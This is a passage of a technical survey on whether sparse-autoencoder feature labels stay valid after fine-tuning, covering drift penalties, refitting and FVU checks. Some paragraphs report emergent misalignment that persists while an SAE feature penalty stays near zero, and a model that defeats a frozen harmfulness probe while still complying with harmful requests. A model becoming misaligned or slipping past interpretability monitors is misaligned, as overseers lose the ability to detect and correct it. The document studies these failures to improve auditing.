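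The data-free variant beat EWC on TRACE by only 0.015, about one standard deviation across seeds, so its clearest advantage is storage. It also did about as well as mixing 10% of each earlier task's training examples into later training, which scored 0.542. The best TRACE score, 0.627, came from a method that uses no SAE and trains a separate low-rank adapter for each task.

The replay variant and SAE feature distillation performed equally well on TRACE. On MedCL the replay variant led by 0.101, but two of the ten tasks accounted for about 85% of that lead, and the average lead on the other eight was 0.02.

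With Llama 3.1 8B, the differences on TRACE were smaller. The public SAEs for its chat version explained only about 57% of the activation variance on the data used, so the researchers trained their own, which explained about 90%. A penalty based on the public SAEs would have missed much of the variance even before fine-tuning began.

Ning and colleagues argue that features are better units to protect than weights because each weight serves many concepts. In their analysis, protecting one task's neurons constrained a second task's features 91 to 96% as strongly as the first task's, compared with 43 to 61% when they protected features. But they selected neurons by Fisher information and features by activation, so the different selection methods could explain part of the gap.

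They also did not try a penalty on raw activations, which would have shown whether the dictionary itself helps. *SAE-FD* includes this comparison. Vicuna-7B averaged 53.5% accuracy on TRACE with the feature penalty and 51.3% with a penalty on raw activations. For Mistral-7B the scores were 57.1% and 56.8%, though the feature penalty reduced forgetting by more than half.

These gains don't show that the features had stable meanings, or even clear ones. The SAEs in *SAE-FD* had 32,768 features but were trained on only the last token of each sample, with up to 2,000 samples from each source. The eight sources the paper lists would supply at most 16,000 activations, about half the number of features.

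### What the limits allow

Someone who wants to keep using the old feature labels would need to change several parts of Ning and colleagues' method. The most important is the minimum movement requirement, which forces drift in the features that respond most to the task. This requirement raised the TRACE score from 0.480 to 0.538 in a test with one seed, but those are the features that an auditor of a medical model would mainly read.

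The drift budget is also generous. For the data-free variant, Ning and colleagues set it at the 90th percentile of the drift that protected features showed during ordinary fine-tuning on the first task, so nine out of ten protected features could drift as far as they had in that run without penalty. A stricter budget may be hard to use, since training became unstable at the 80th percentile.

Averaging over tokens hides changes in rare features here too. Suppose a feature fires with a strength of 10 on one token in 10,000. If fine-tuning stops it firing, its mean drift is 0.001, compared with a budget of 0.15 in the Llama experiments.

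The replay variant checks each token separately, but a tolerance of one standard deviation allows a large shift. In the earlier worked example of a JumpReLU feature, an upward shift of 1 reduced precision from 88% to 31%. The standard deviation of that feature's pre-activations over all tokens is about 1.1, so the replay penalty for this shift would be zero.

The replay variant also uses the wrong reference for old labels. It stores activations after the model has learned each task, so it preserves any drift that task caused. Calibration to the original labels requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the original model, as the data-free variant does.

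The text used to compute the penalty also matters. A model trained on baking documents may add a baking signal to every page it processes. The data-free variant would let the baking features grow stronger on baking text without checking whether they also grow stronger on a page about tax law. Computing the penalty on general text would fix this, and it could be the same text used for interleaving. Neither Ning and colleagues nor *SAE-FD* tested that combination.

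### Preserving features in CLIP

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) first measured how badly an SAE trained on the original model fails after fine-tuning. They trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 features, 16 of them active per image, on the final image representations of the original CLIP model. Then they fine-tuned CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs and applied the frozen SAE to the fine-tuned model. The SAE's training images also came from ImageNet, so the failure is due to model shift, whereas the study of LoRA-adapted CLIP had changed the images too.

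The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with three ways of limiting drift. Weight averaging takes the mean of the original and fine-tuned weights. The L2 penalty adds the squared change in the representation to the loss. Morelli and colleagues propose the third method, SAE-FT. Overlap is the share of active features that a model has in common with the original. The last column gives the average accuracy on four altered or harder versions of ImageNet.

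| Model | FVU | Feature overlap | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Weight averaging | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| L2 penalty | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The accuracies for ordinary fine-tuning and weight averaging come from earlier papers.

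Morelli and colleagues conclude from the overlap of 0.19 that ordinary fine-tuning erased about 80% of the semantic concepts. The FVU of 1.28 suggests that at least part of this loss is only apparent, because the encoder no longer fits its input and misses concepts that are still there. The fine-tuned model also classifies ImageNet better than before, which would be unlikely if it had lost most of its visual concepts.

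The representations had changed by more than a rotation, though. The fine-tuned model scored only 0.40 against the original on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotation and uniform scaling.

SAE-FT adds two terms to the classification loss. Let $\Delta x$ be the change in an image's representation and $\Delta f_i$ the change in feature $i$. The residual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{resid}} = \Big\| \Delta x - \sum_i \Delta f_i\, d_i \Big\|^2 .$$

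The loss discourages changes in the part of the representation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The sum in the formula is the change in the SAE's reconstruction, so what remains is the change in its error. Morelli and colleagues instead describe the loss as keeping the change within the span of the SAE's directions. That would be less useful, because the dictionary has four times as many directions as the representation has dimensions, so its span is probably the whole space.

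The second term, the feature-preservation penalty, applies only to features that were inactive in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i:\, f_i(x^{\text{old}}) = 0} \big| f_i(x^{\text{new}}) \big| .$$

TopK keeps a fixed number of features active, so a penalty on added features also limits the loss of old ones. It does not penalise changes in the strength of the original features. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, and its "schooner" feature was the strongest. SAE-FT kept both the "schooner" and "pirate ship" features active but made "pirate ship" the stronger one.

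SAE-FT was clearly more robust than ordinary fine-tuning but barely better than the L2 penalty. Its advantage over L2 was larger on a wildlife camera dataset, where it scored 38.1 on unfamiliar test data and L2 scored 34.7. Original CLIP did very poorly on that dataset, so the model had to change more. SAE-FT's performance depends on the choice of SAE. When the SAE had 32 active features instead of 16 and the penalty was not retuned, accuracy on one of the shifted datasets fell from 78.5% to 72.0%.

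A fine-tuned model can be accurate even if the old SAE no longer works well on it. Weight averaging was almost as robust as SAE-FT, but its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.65 and it kept fewer than half of the features. The L2 penalty is a serious alternative to SAE-FT if the goal is a usable SAE, since it had a slightly lower FVU and needs no dictionary during training, although SAE-FT kept more of the same features active.

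### Stable readings and changed meanings

A penalty can hold a feature's activation steady without preserving what that activation indicates. Suppose 100 features fire on a token in Gemma 2 9B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 dimensions. Fixing those 100 feature values imposes 100 linear conditions on the vector. It can still move in the other 3,484 dimensions without changing the data-free penalty, as long as no inactive feature reaches its threshold.

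The replay variant leaves less room for the activation to change without penalty. The 16,384 pre-activations together determine the activation, so any large change should push some of them over budget. SAE-FT uses its residual loss to penalise changes that its feature penalty misses. Penalising only a few selected features leaves the most room for unpenalised change.

The part of an activation that an SAE misses can affect the model's performance. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of the SAE error vector from the activation with a linear map, so the error isn't just random noise. The other half raised the model's loss in proportion to its size when they ran the model on reconstructions. Their tests included SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of the layers where Ning and colleagues applied their penalty.

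In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the SAE features that best matched a probe flipped about a third of the probe's predictions from SAE reconstructions, but almost none of its predictions from the original activations. Most of the information the probe used was outside those features.

A penalty on SAE features can stay low while fine-tuning makes a model misaligned. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice and penalised changes in 20 SAE features that controlled emergent misalignment. The penalty applied only when a feature moved in the harmful direction. After one epoch, the strongest penalty had reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were incoherent. With longer training, the misalignment returned. One model, trained for two epochs with a weaker penalty, gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time,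 although the penalty term had stayed near zero.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu thought the features were unlikely to have changed meaning, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. Good reconstruction is weak evidence for this, because *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs on Gemma 3 1B and found almost no correlation between reconstruction error (FVU) and errors in predicting the direction of the features' combined effects on behaviour.

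Their better evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces activations in one model with those from another. When they replaced the retrained model's layer-20 activation with the original model's at every generated token, the misalignment disappeared, so it depended on something at or before that layer. A new search also found other features there that could steer the behaviour, and penalising a larger set that included them reduced the misalignment.

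The model evidently used other routes, but replacing the whole activation can't show whether they ran only through other features or also through the SAE's error. The penalty was computed on the financial training answers, so even with a value near zero, the 20 features may still have been active on the test prompts.

Patching the two parts of the activation separately would locate the change. Write each activation as a reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. On the same text, the experimenter would insert two hybrids into the fine-tuned model:

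$$\hat{x}^{\text{old}} + e^{\text{new}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{new}} + e^{\text{old}} .$$

If the new behaviour survives the first replacement but disappears under the second, it depends on the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, so the features can look normal while the model behaves differently. If it disappears under the first but survives the second, it depends on the features, and someone inspecting them could in principle see the change.

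Neither main paper tests whether the feature labels still hold after fine-tuning. Ning and colleagues report no reconstruction or label test after training. Morelli and colleagues check reconstruction and overlap, but they designed their loss to preserve both, so good values mainly show that the optimisation worked. They also show that the active features point more towards the correct class after SAE-FT, but that calculation assumes each direction still has its labelled meaning.

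A direct test on CLIP would be easy because ImageNet labels schooners and pirate ships separately. One could compute the precision and recall of both features on the test images before and after fine-tuning, and repeat this for a random sample of features with matching classes. The classifier on top of the representation also changes during training, so the test should include steering, to check that adding the "schooner" direction still raises the score for schooners.

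For language models, the test needs labelled text that was not used in the penalty and a new probe for each concept, trained on the fine-tuned model's raw activations. The probe must be new because training against a frozen probe can make it unreliable. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), such training could reduce the frozen probe's loss to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests, but probes trained from scratch could still detect the harmfulness. If a new probe detects a concept on tokens where the old feature is inactive, the model still represents the concept and the feature has lost recall.

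## Refitting the autoencoder to the fine-tuned model

A developer can penalise feature drift only during fine-tuning, so someone who downloads a finished model has to work on the SAE instead. In order of increasing compute, they can re-estimate a few of the SAE's constants, continue training it on the new model's activations, or train a new SAE.

### Re-estimating the constants

Suppose that fine-tuning only rescales every activation and adds a constant offset, so that $x' = \alpha x + c$. Running the same text through both models gives the old mean $\mu$ and the new mean $\mu'$, and one can correct the old SAE $S$ without any training:

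$$S'(x') = c + \alpha\, S\!\Big(\frac{x' - c}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|x'-\mu'\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2}}, \qquad c = \mu' - \alpha\mu .$$

The correction restores each new activation to its old form, so every feature fires exactly as it did before. Outlier tokens should be left out when estimating $\alpha$, since a few could determine it almost alone. Both models must also run on the same text. If $\mu$ came from web pages and $\mu'$ from court records, $c$ would contain the records' legal content, and subtracting it would make the legal features fire too little.

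*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* applied the norm part of this correction before training *Gemma Scope* SAEs further, measuring the root mean square norm of the new activations and rescaling the weights to match. When Lieberum and colleagues tested rescaling alone on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, it did not help, so the norm was not the main problem there.

One could also adjust each feature's threshold until the feature fires as often on a fixed text as it did before fine-tuning. *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (2026) does something similar for an image network. It keeps the learned weights fixed and adjusts only the sparsity coefficients, using a small set of unlabelled corrupted images. New thresholds restore the old firing pattern after a constant offset, but only the firing rate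 after a rotation. In the earlier worked example, a 45-degree rotation lowered recall to 70% and precision to 84%. Lowering the threshold from 3 to about 2.7 restores the firing rate and raises recall to 79%, but reduces precision to 71%.

Matching the old rate can also hide a real change in the model. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found became more active after harmful fine-tuning, and raising its threshold to cancel that increase would have removed the warning.

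If fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space, we could estimate the rotation by comparing activations for the same tokens in both models. Finding the $R$ that minimises $\sum_t \|x'_t - R x_t\|^2$ is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a closed-form solution. The corrected SAE would be $R\,S(R^{\top}x')$. No study appears to have tried this on a fine-tuned language model, and it would fail if fine-tuning rotated different concepts by different amounts.

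In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a Procrustes rotation for data shift, but change only the decoder. They rotate the dictionary towards the directions in which the new activations have most of their energy, then refit it by ridge regression to reconstruct those activations. In their tests, this matched or beat full retraining on measures of causal faithfulness, which check whether removing features affects the model as expected. Because the encoder stays fixed, each feature fires on the same tokens as before, so precision and recall for the old label cannot improve. If a feature misfires, the regression may give it the direction of whatever it now fires on, which improves reconstruction by changing the feature's meaning. Lim and colleagues note that keeping the activations does not guarantee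 the same semantics.

The table lists what each option should repair. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, because no study appears to have tested the methods separately for each kind of change.

| Option | Offset or norm | Rotation | New direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate scale, biases and thresholds | Repairs it if it is the same for every token | Restores firing rates only | Can reduce false firings but can't represent the direction |
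| Train the old SAE further | Repairs it | Repairs features that fire often enough in the training text | Represents it only if some feature takes on a new role |
| Train a new SAE | Repairs it | Repairs it | Can represent it if the training text contains it |

### Training the old SAE further

Kissane and colleagues continued training their Mistral-7B base SAE on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of general text. The resulting SAE was comparable in loss and explained variance to a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer features per token. It also handled the outlier tokens that they had to exclude when testing the original SAE.

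The further training used 1/160 as many tokens as the original training but about a tenth as many steps (roughly 20,000 against 195,000), because its batches held 256 activations instead of 4,096. Kissane and colleagues kept the original learning rate and sparsity penalty, and since this was their first attempt, a better recipe may exist. They evaluated the SAE on general text, so the experiment shows that further training can repair model shift but provides little evidence about chat transcripts. They did not test whether the features were still interpretable.

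Rare features are the most likely to be out of date after refitting, because a feature in a ReLU SAE gets no gradient from tokens on which it doesn't fire. Over 5 million tokens, a feature that fires once in a million tokens gets about five updates, and one that fires once in 10 million has a 61% chance of getting none. If the model's representation has rotated, common features could follow the rotation while rare ones keep their old directions. This would barely affect the average reconstruction error. A feature that stopped firing entirely because of the rotation could not recover through this gradient.

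McDougall and colleagues refitted the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs on conversations. They report that starting from the base SAE speeds up convergence and makes the base and refitted SAEs directly comparable. They also cite Kissane and colleagues for the claim that the features stay interpretable, but the 5-million-token experiment did not test that claim.

A short round of training can also target the model's outputs. For the last 25 million tokens of training, Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE spliced in to the usual reconstruction loss. This reduced the extra loss caused by splicing by 20 to 50%. For ReLU SAEs, single features became better at detecting concepts, but removing features became less effective at correcting a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation. The language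 model did not change in this experiment, so the loss with the SAE spliced in can improve substantially even when there is no drift to repair.

### Training a new SAE

A new SAE avoids the old constants, but its quality depends on how the training text is fed to the model. The usual method joins documents and cuts the result into blocks of fixed length, so a block often contains the end of one document followed by the start of another. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that this harms SAEs for chat models, because a conversation's activations depend partly on unrelated text. Its method, FAST, feeds each conversation to the model separately, in the chat format used for fine-tuning.

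They compared FAST with two versions of block training, using 40.96 million tokens each. GPT-4o then rated features from 1 to 5 according to how consistent their five strongest examples were. For the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, the share of features rated 4 or 5 was:

| Training method | High-quality features |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text in blocks | 7.0% |
| Conversations in blocks | 10.2% |
| Separate conversations (FAST) | 21.1% |

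Changing the data thus added about 3 points, and keeping the conversations separate added another 11. The longer contexts that FAST allowed explain little of its advantage in reconstruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version of FAST limited to the same 2,048 tokens as block training still had a 35% lower squared error than block training, and its error on special tokens such as turn markers was about one-sixth as large.

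Even with FAST, almost four in five features scored 3 or less. Ratings based on the strongest examples also don't measure recall. In a further control, Li and colleagues put 512 unrelated tokens before each conversation and found that the training gradients became noisier. This supports their explanation, but they didn't measure the quality of the features in this control.

Developers could save compute by training a new SAE on less text, but its features might then depend on the amount of text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens or more, the language model's loss with the SAE spliced in was usually very close to its loss with the 500-million-token version. Automated interpretability scores did not improve consistently with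 more data, and some SAEs trained on less data scored higher than the 500-million-token version.

Individual features were much harder to reproduce. The table shows what share of the features in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B also appeared in the 500-million-token version, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching on both encoder and decoder.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
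| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More data would not necessarily bring these shares near 100%, because Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared only 30 to 42% of their features when only the seed differed. By a weaker criterion, the encoder and decoder of the BatchTopK SAE agreed on a partner for two-thirds of the features at 5 million tokens, but such partners can mean different things. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the smaller SAE's feature responded to words about medicine and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

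Kissane and colleagues' figure of 5 million tokens is not directly comparable, because their SAE started from a trained dictionary and probably kept many of its features. But both experiments give reason not to judge a refit by its loss alone.

### Choosing the training text

SAE training can use general text, text from the fine-tuning task, or both. General text is a natural choice for keeping old labels, since the SAE first learned its features from it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses educational web pages even for the chat versions of Qwen3. But general text may contain too few examples of what fine-tuning taught the model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) recounts that Kissane and others found a refusal feature in an SAE trained on chat data but not in one trained on general text.

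Training on task text alone may not add the missing features. An experiment on Gemma 2B compared three ways of fitting an SAE to school and college textbooks, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject: training a general SAE further, training a small new SAE, and training a small SAE on the general one's reconstruction errors. The first two preserved the model's predictions on the textbooks slightly better than the third.

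Further training hardly changed the general SAE's encoder. Its features fired about as often on web text as before, and the examples that activated them most strongly were the same, so it had gained no recognisably new features. The small SAE trained on the errors found features that were rarer on web text and less like the old ones. In a blind comparison, two people also rated its features as more specific to the subject than those of the small SAE trained directly.

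This experiment kept the language model fixed, so it tested only data shift. An encoder that barely changes is useful to someone who wants to keep the old feature labels. After model shift, however, it could be a problem, because the decoder might compensate for most of the error while leaving misfiring features uncorrected. Comparing the encoder before and after a refit, on a model known to have drifted, would show whether this happens.

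*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) freezes the old SAE, trains a second one to predict the old SAE's error $e = x - \hat{x}$ on text from the new domain, and adds the two outputs. The second SAE has no decoder bias, so it contributes nothing unless one of its features fires. This works well when fine-tuning adds new directions, and the old features keep their labels and readings. It would not repair an old feature that misfires after fine-tuning. The false contribution $f_i d_i$ would appear in the error with a minus sign, and the second SAE might learn a feature just to cancel it, which an auditor could mistake for a new concept.

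Task text also affects thresholds, because the right cut-off depends on how common a concept is. Suppose the threshold of the feature in the worked example settles where half of the borderline tokens contain the concept. The threshold is then 3.4 if the concept is present in 1% of tokens and 2.9 if it is present in 10%. On general text, a feature fitted to text with the higher rate would fire falsely about five times as often as one fitted to general text. A mixture of general and task text is the natural compromise, with enough general text to keep common thresholds in place and enough task text to represent what is new. No study appears to have measured which ratio keeps the old features best calibrated.

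Oversampling unusual activations has a similar drawback. Ghosh and colleagues tried choosing activations that were as far apart as possible, which raised the average activation norm by 29% at 5 million tokens. Automated interpretability scores were higher than with random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse.

### Adapting the model to the SAE

One can also freeze the SAE and change the language model. Chen and colleagues spliced an SAE into a model and trained low-rank adapters to make its predictions match those of the original model without the SAE. Training on 15 million tokens removed 30 to 55% of the loss that *Gemma Scope* SAEs had added. Adapting only the layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers.

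For JumpReLU SAEs, the adapters had to come after the SAE, because earlier ones could have changed how many features fired. This placement leaves the SAE's input unchanged, so a misfiring feature misfires just as often. Only the later layers' response to the reconstruction changes. Adapters before a TopK SAE could in principle move a fine-tuned model's activations back towards those the old encoder was trained on. Chen and colleagues did not try this, since their SAEs were trained on the same models they adapted, and their objective rewards matching outputs rather than correct labels.

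The larger objection is that the adapted model differs from the original. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a medical chatbot has learned to hide its uncertainty. The adapters could weaken that behaviour or move it into computations the SAE doesn't capture, and the auditor's findings would describe a model that no patient uses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some applications, but argue that their method brings the combined outputs of the model and SAE closer to the original model's. A developer could avoid the problem by deploying the adapted model.

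There is little reason to accept this drawback just to lower the loss. Karvonen found that a short refit of the SAE did slightly better than adapters on all layers and much better than adapters on only the layers after it. Combining the two methods added almost nothing, so they seem to correct the same error.

### Checking the labels again

When an SAE is frozen, any change in its readings must come from the model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore applies the base model's SAE to each fine-tuned version, so that the readings share one set of features. Refitting loses this advantage because a feature keeps its number, but its encoder row, threshold and direction may all change. Some of that change comes from retraining itself, and running the same refit on the unchanged model would measure how much.

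A quick first check is to run the old SAE on the old model and the refitted SAE on the new model, using the same general text, and correlate each feature's activations token by token. Features with a low correlation need new labels. A high correlation suggests that the old label still holds on that text. For the features an auditor relies on, precision and recall should also be checked on task text, using a random sample of firings. Steering would then show whether each direction still has its old effect. *Gemma Scope 2* would be a good starting point because it includes both the original and the refitted SAEs.

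With a new SAE, none of the old numbers apply, and every feature needs a label. Matching the new features to old ones can suggest labels but can't confirm them, as the medical and mathematical pair shows.

### When not to trust a frozen SAE

Refitting and relabelling cost enough that it helps to know when they are necessary. FVU can serve as a warning because it needs no labels and can be computed for a single input:

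$$\text{FVU}(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x - \mu\|^2}.$$

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used it to decide when to steer the image model CLIP with an SAE. Their method strengthens the features that are active for an image, which pushes the image's representation further from the average image. They show that the SAE's error adds an unwanted push about $\sqrt{\text{FVU}(x)}$ times as long as the intended one.

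One study trained a single SAE on three image collections together and measured how steering changed classification accuracy. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, where FVU was about 0.21, and by 3.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where FVU was 0.44. It fell by 3.0 points on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, where FVU was 1.93. The SAE's training data included the bird photographs, so including some data from a domain may not be enough if other data dominates the mixture.

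Chatzoudis and colleagues then set a limit at a high quantile of the FVU on unlabelled training images from the first two collections, and did not steer any image whose FVU exceeded it. The table gives the accuracy on four collections the SAE had not seen, with the limit at the 99th percentile.

| Images | No steering | Steering all | Steering below the limit | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
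| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7% |
| Food | 80.7% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 0.9% |
| Satellite (EuroSAT) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 86% |

The limit prevented the large losses on aircraft and scenes. On food, it blocked nearly all steering, although steering would have helped slightly. The satellite results are more worrying because steering was harmful on many images that the SAE reconstructed comparatively well. With a stricter limit, at the 90th percentile, the method steered 54% of the satellite images and accuracy fell to 30.4%, lower than when it steered all of them.

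CLIP did not change in this study, but the same test could work for a fine-tuned language model. One would record the 99th percentile of per-token FVU on the original model, then count how many tokens exceed that threshold when the fine-tuned model runs on the same text. If nothing has changed, about 1% will. A much larger share would be a reason to stop relying on the frozen SAE until someone has checked or refitted it. Repeating the count on task text would show the combined effect of the change in model and the change in text, and looking at which tokens exceed the threshold could reveal a failure confined to one topic.

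The test works only if a few huge dimensions don't dominate the variance. For three *Gemma Scope* SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Delisle and Tan found that FVU outside the dominant direction was only about 6% higher than ordinary FVU, so the usual formula is adequate for them. For Qwen-2.5-7B, where one direction holds almost all the variance, the test should leave that direction out of both the error and the variance.
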